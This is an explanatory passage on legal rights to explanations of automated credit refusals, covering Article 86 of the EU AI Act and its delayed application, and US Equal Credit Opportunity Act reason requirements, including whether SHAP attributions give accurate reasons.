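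A feature attribution is harder to defend. The Court didn't discuss LIME or SHAP, but the words "actually applied" suggest that an account has to be faithful as well as clear. Attributions can be both unfaithful and unclear, and a language model's letter about the refusal can easily be unfaithful.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR's right applies only to solely automated decisions, but many lenders have an officer who reads the model's score and then decides. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, covers decisions that an organisation bases on a high-risk system's output. If such a decision significantly affects someone and she believes it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where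 other EU law doesn't already give her that right. Credit assessment is among the high-risk uses, as the National Law Review notes in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

It is harder to say when she can use it. Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), told consumers that Article 86 would apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Parliament and the Council, in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed many of the Act's rules because technical standards and national enforcement arrangements were late. The text in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026) leaves Article 86's date unchanged but postpones until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify credit systems as high-risk. As of December 2026, the right is therefore formally in force, but the rules that identify the systems it covers are not. A court may have to decide whether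 an applicant can rely on it before the end of 2027.

Some applicants may have to wait longer. The Act will apply to a high-risk system in use before that date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private lender that keeps its present network might therefore owe the applicant nothing under Article 86.

Where the article applies, a list of feature scores wouldn't meet the requirement to explain the system's role. The lender would have to say, for example, that its officers refuse everyone who scores below 50 unless they find an error in the file. It could truthfully say that without knowing why the network gave the applicant 40. It is less clear whether that would also explain the "main elements" of the decision. If the officer merely followed the score, the main elements were whatever produced it,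 and the lender would still need a faithful account of the network.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law set more specific rules for credit long before neural networks were common. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a refused applicant is entitled to the specific, principal reasons for the refusal. The lender can't just say that she failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary on the regulation requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, so a lender that blamed frequent job changes would break the rules if its model didn't use that factor.

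With the points system, the reasons are easy to find. The commentary lets a lender compare an applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who just passed. If the eight kinds of applicant are equally common, the averages for all applicants are 1 point for income, 0.5 for history and 0.5 for debt. The averages for those who just passed are 2, 0.5 and 0.5. The applicant has 2, 0 and 0, so under either comparison the reasons are her history and her debt, the two factors on which she scores below average.

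A network with a billion weights doesn't award points for each factor, so the lender would need something like SHAP to divide the score among them. The law doesn't prohibit such an explanation just because it is post-hoc, but the explanation must be accurate. Two runs of SHAP can rank different features first, as Hwang and colleagues found, so the lender should change each factor it intends to cite and confirm that the network's score changes too.

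The commentary doesn't require the lender to say how or why a factor counted against an applicant. Naming the factor, such as "length of credit history", is enough. She would learn which facts to work on, but if she suspected the lender was using her credit history as a sign of poverty, the notice would give her no way to check.
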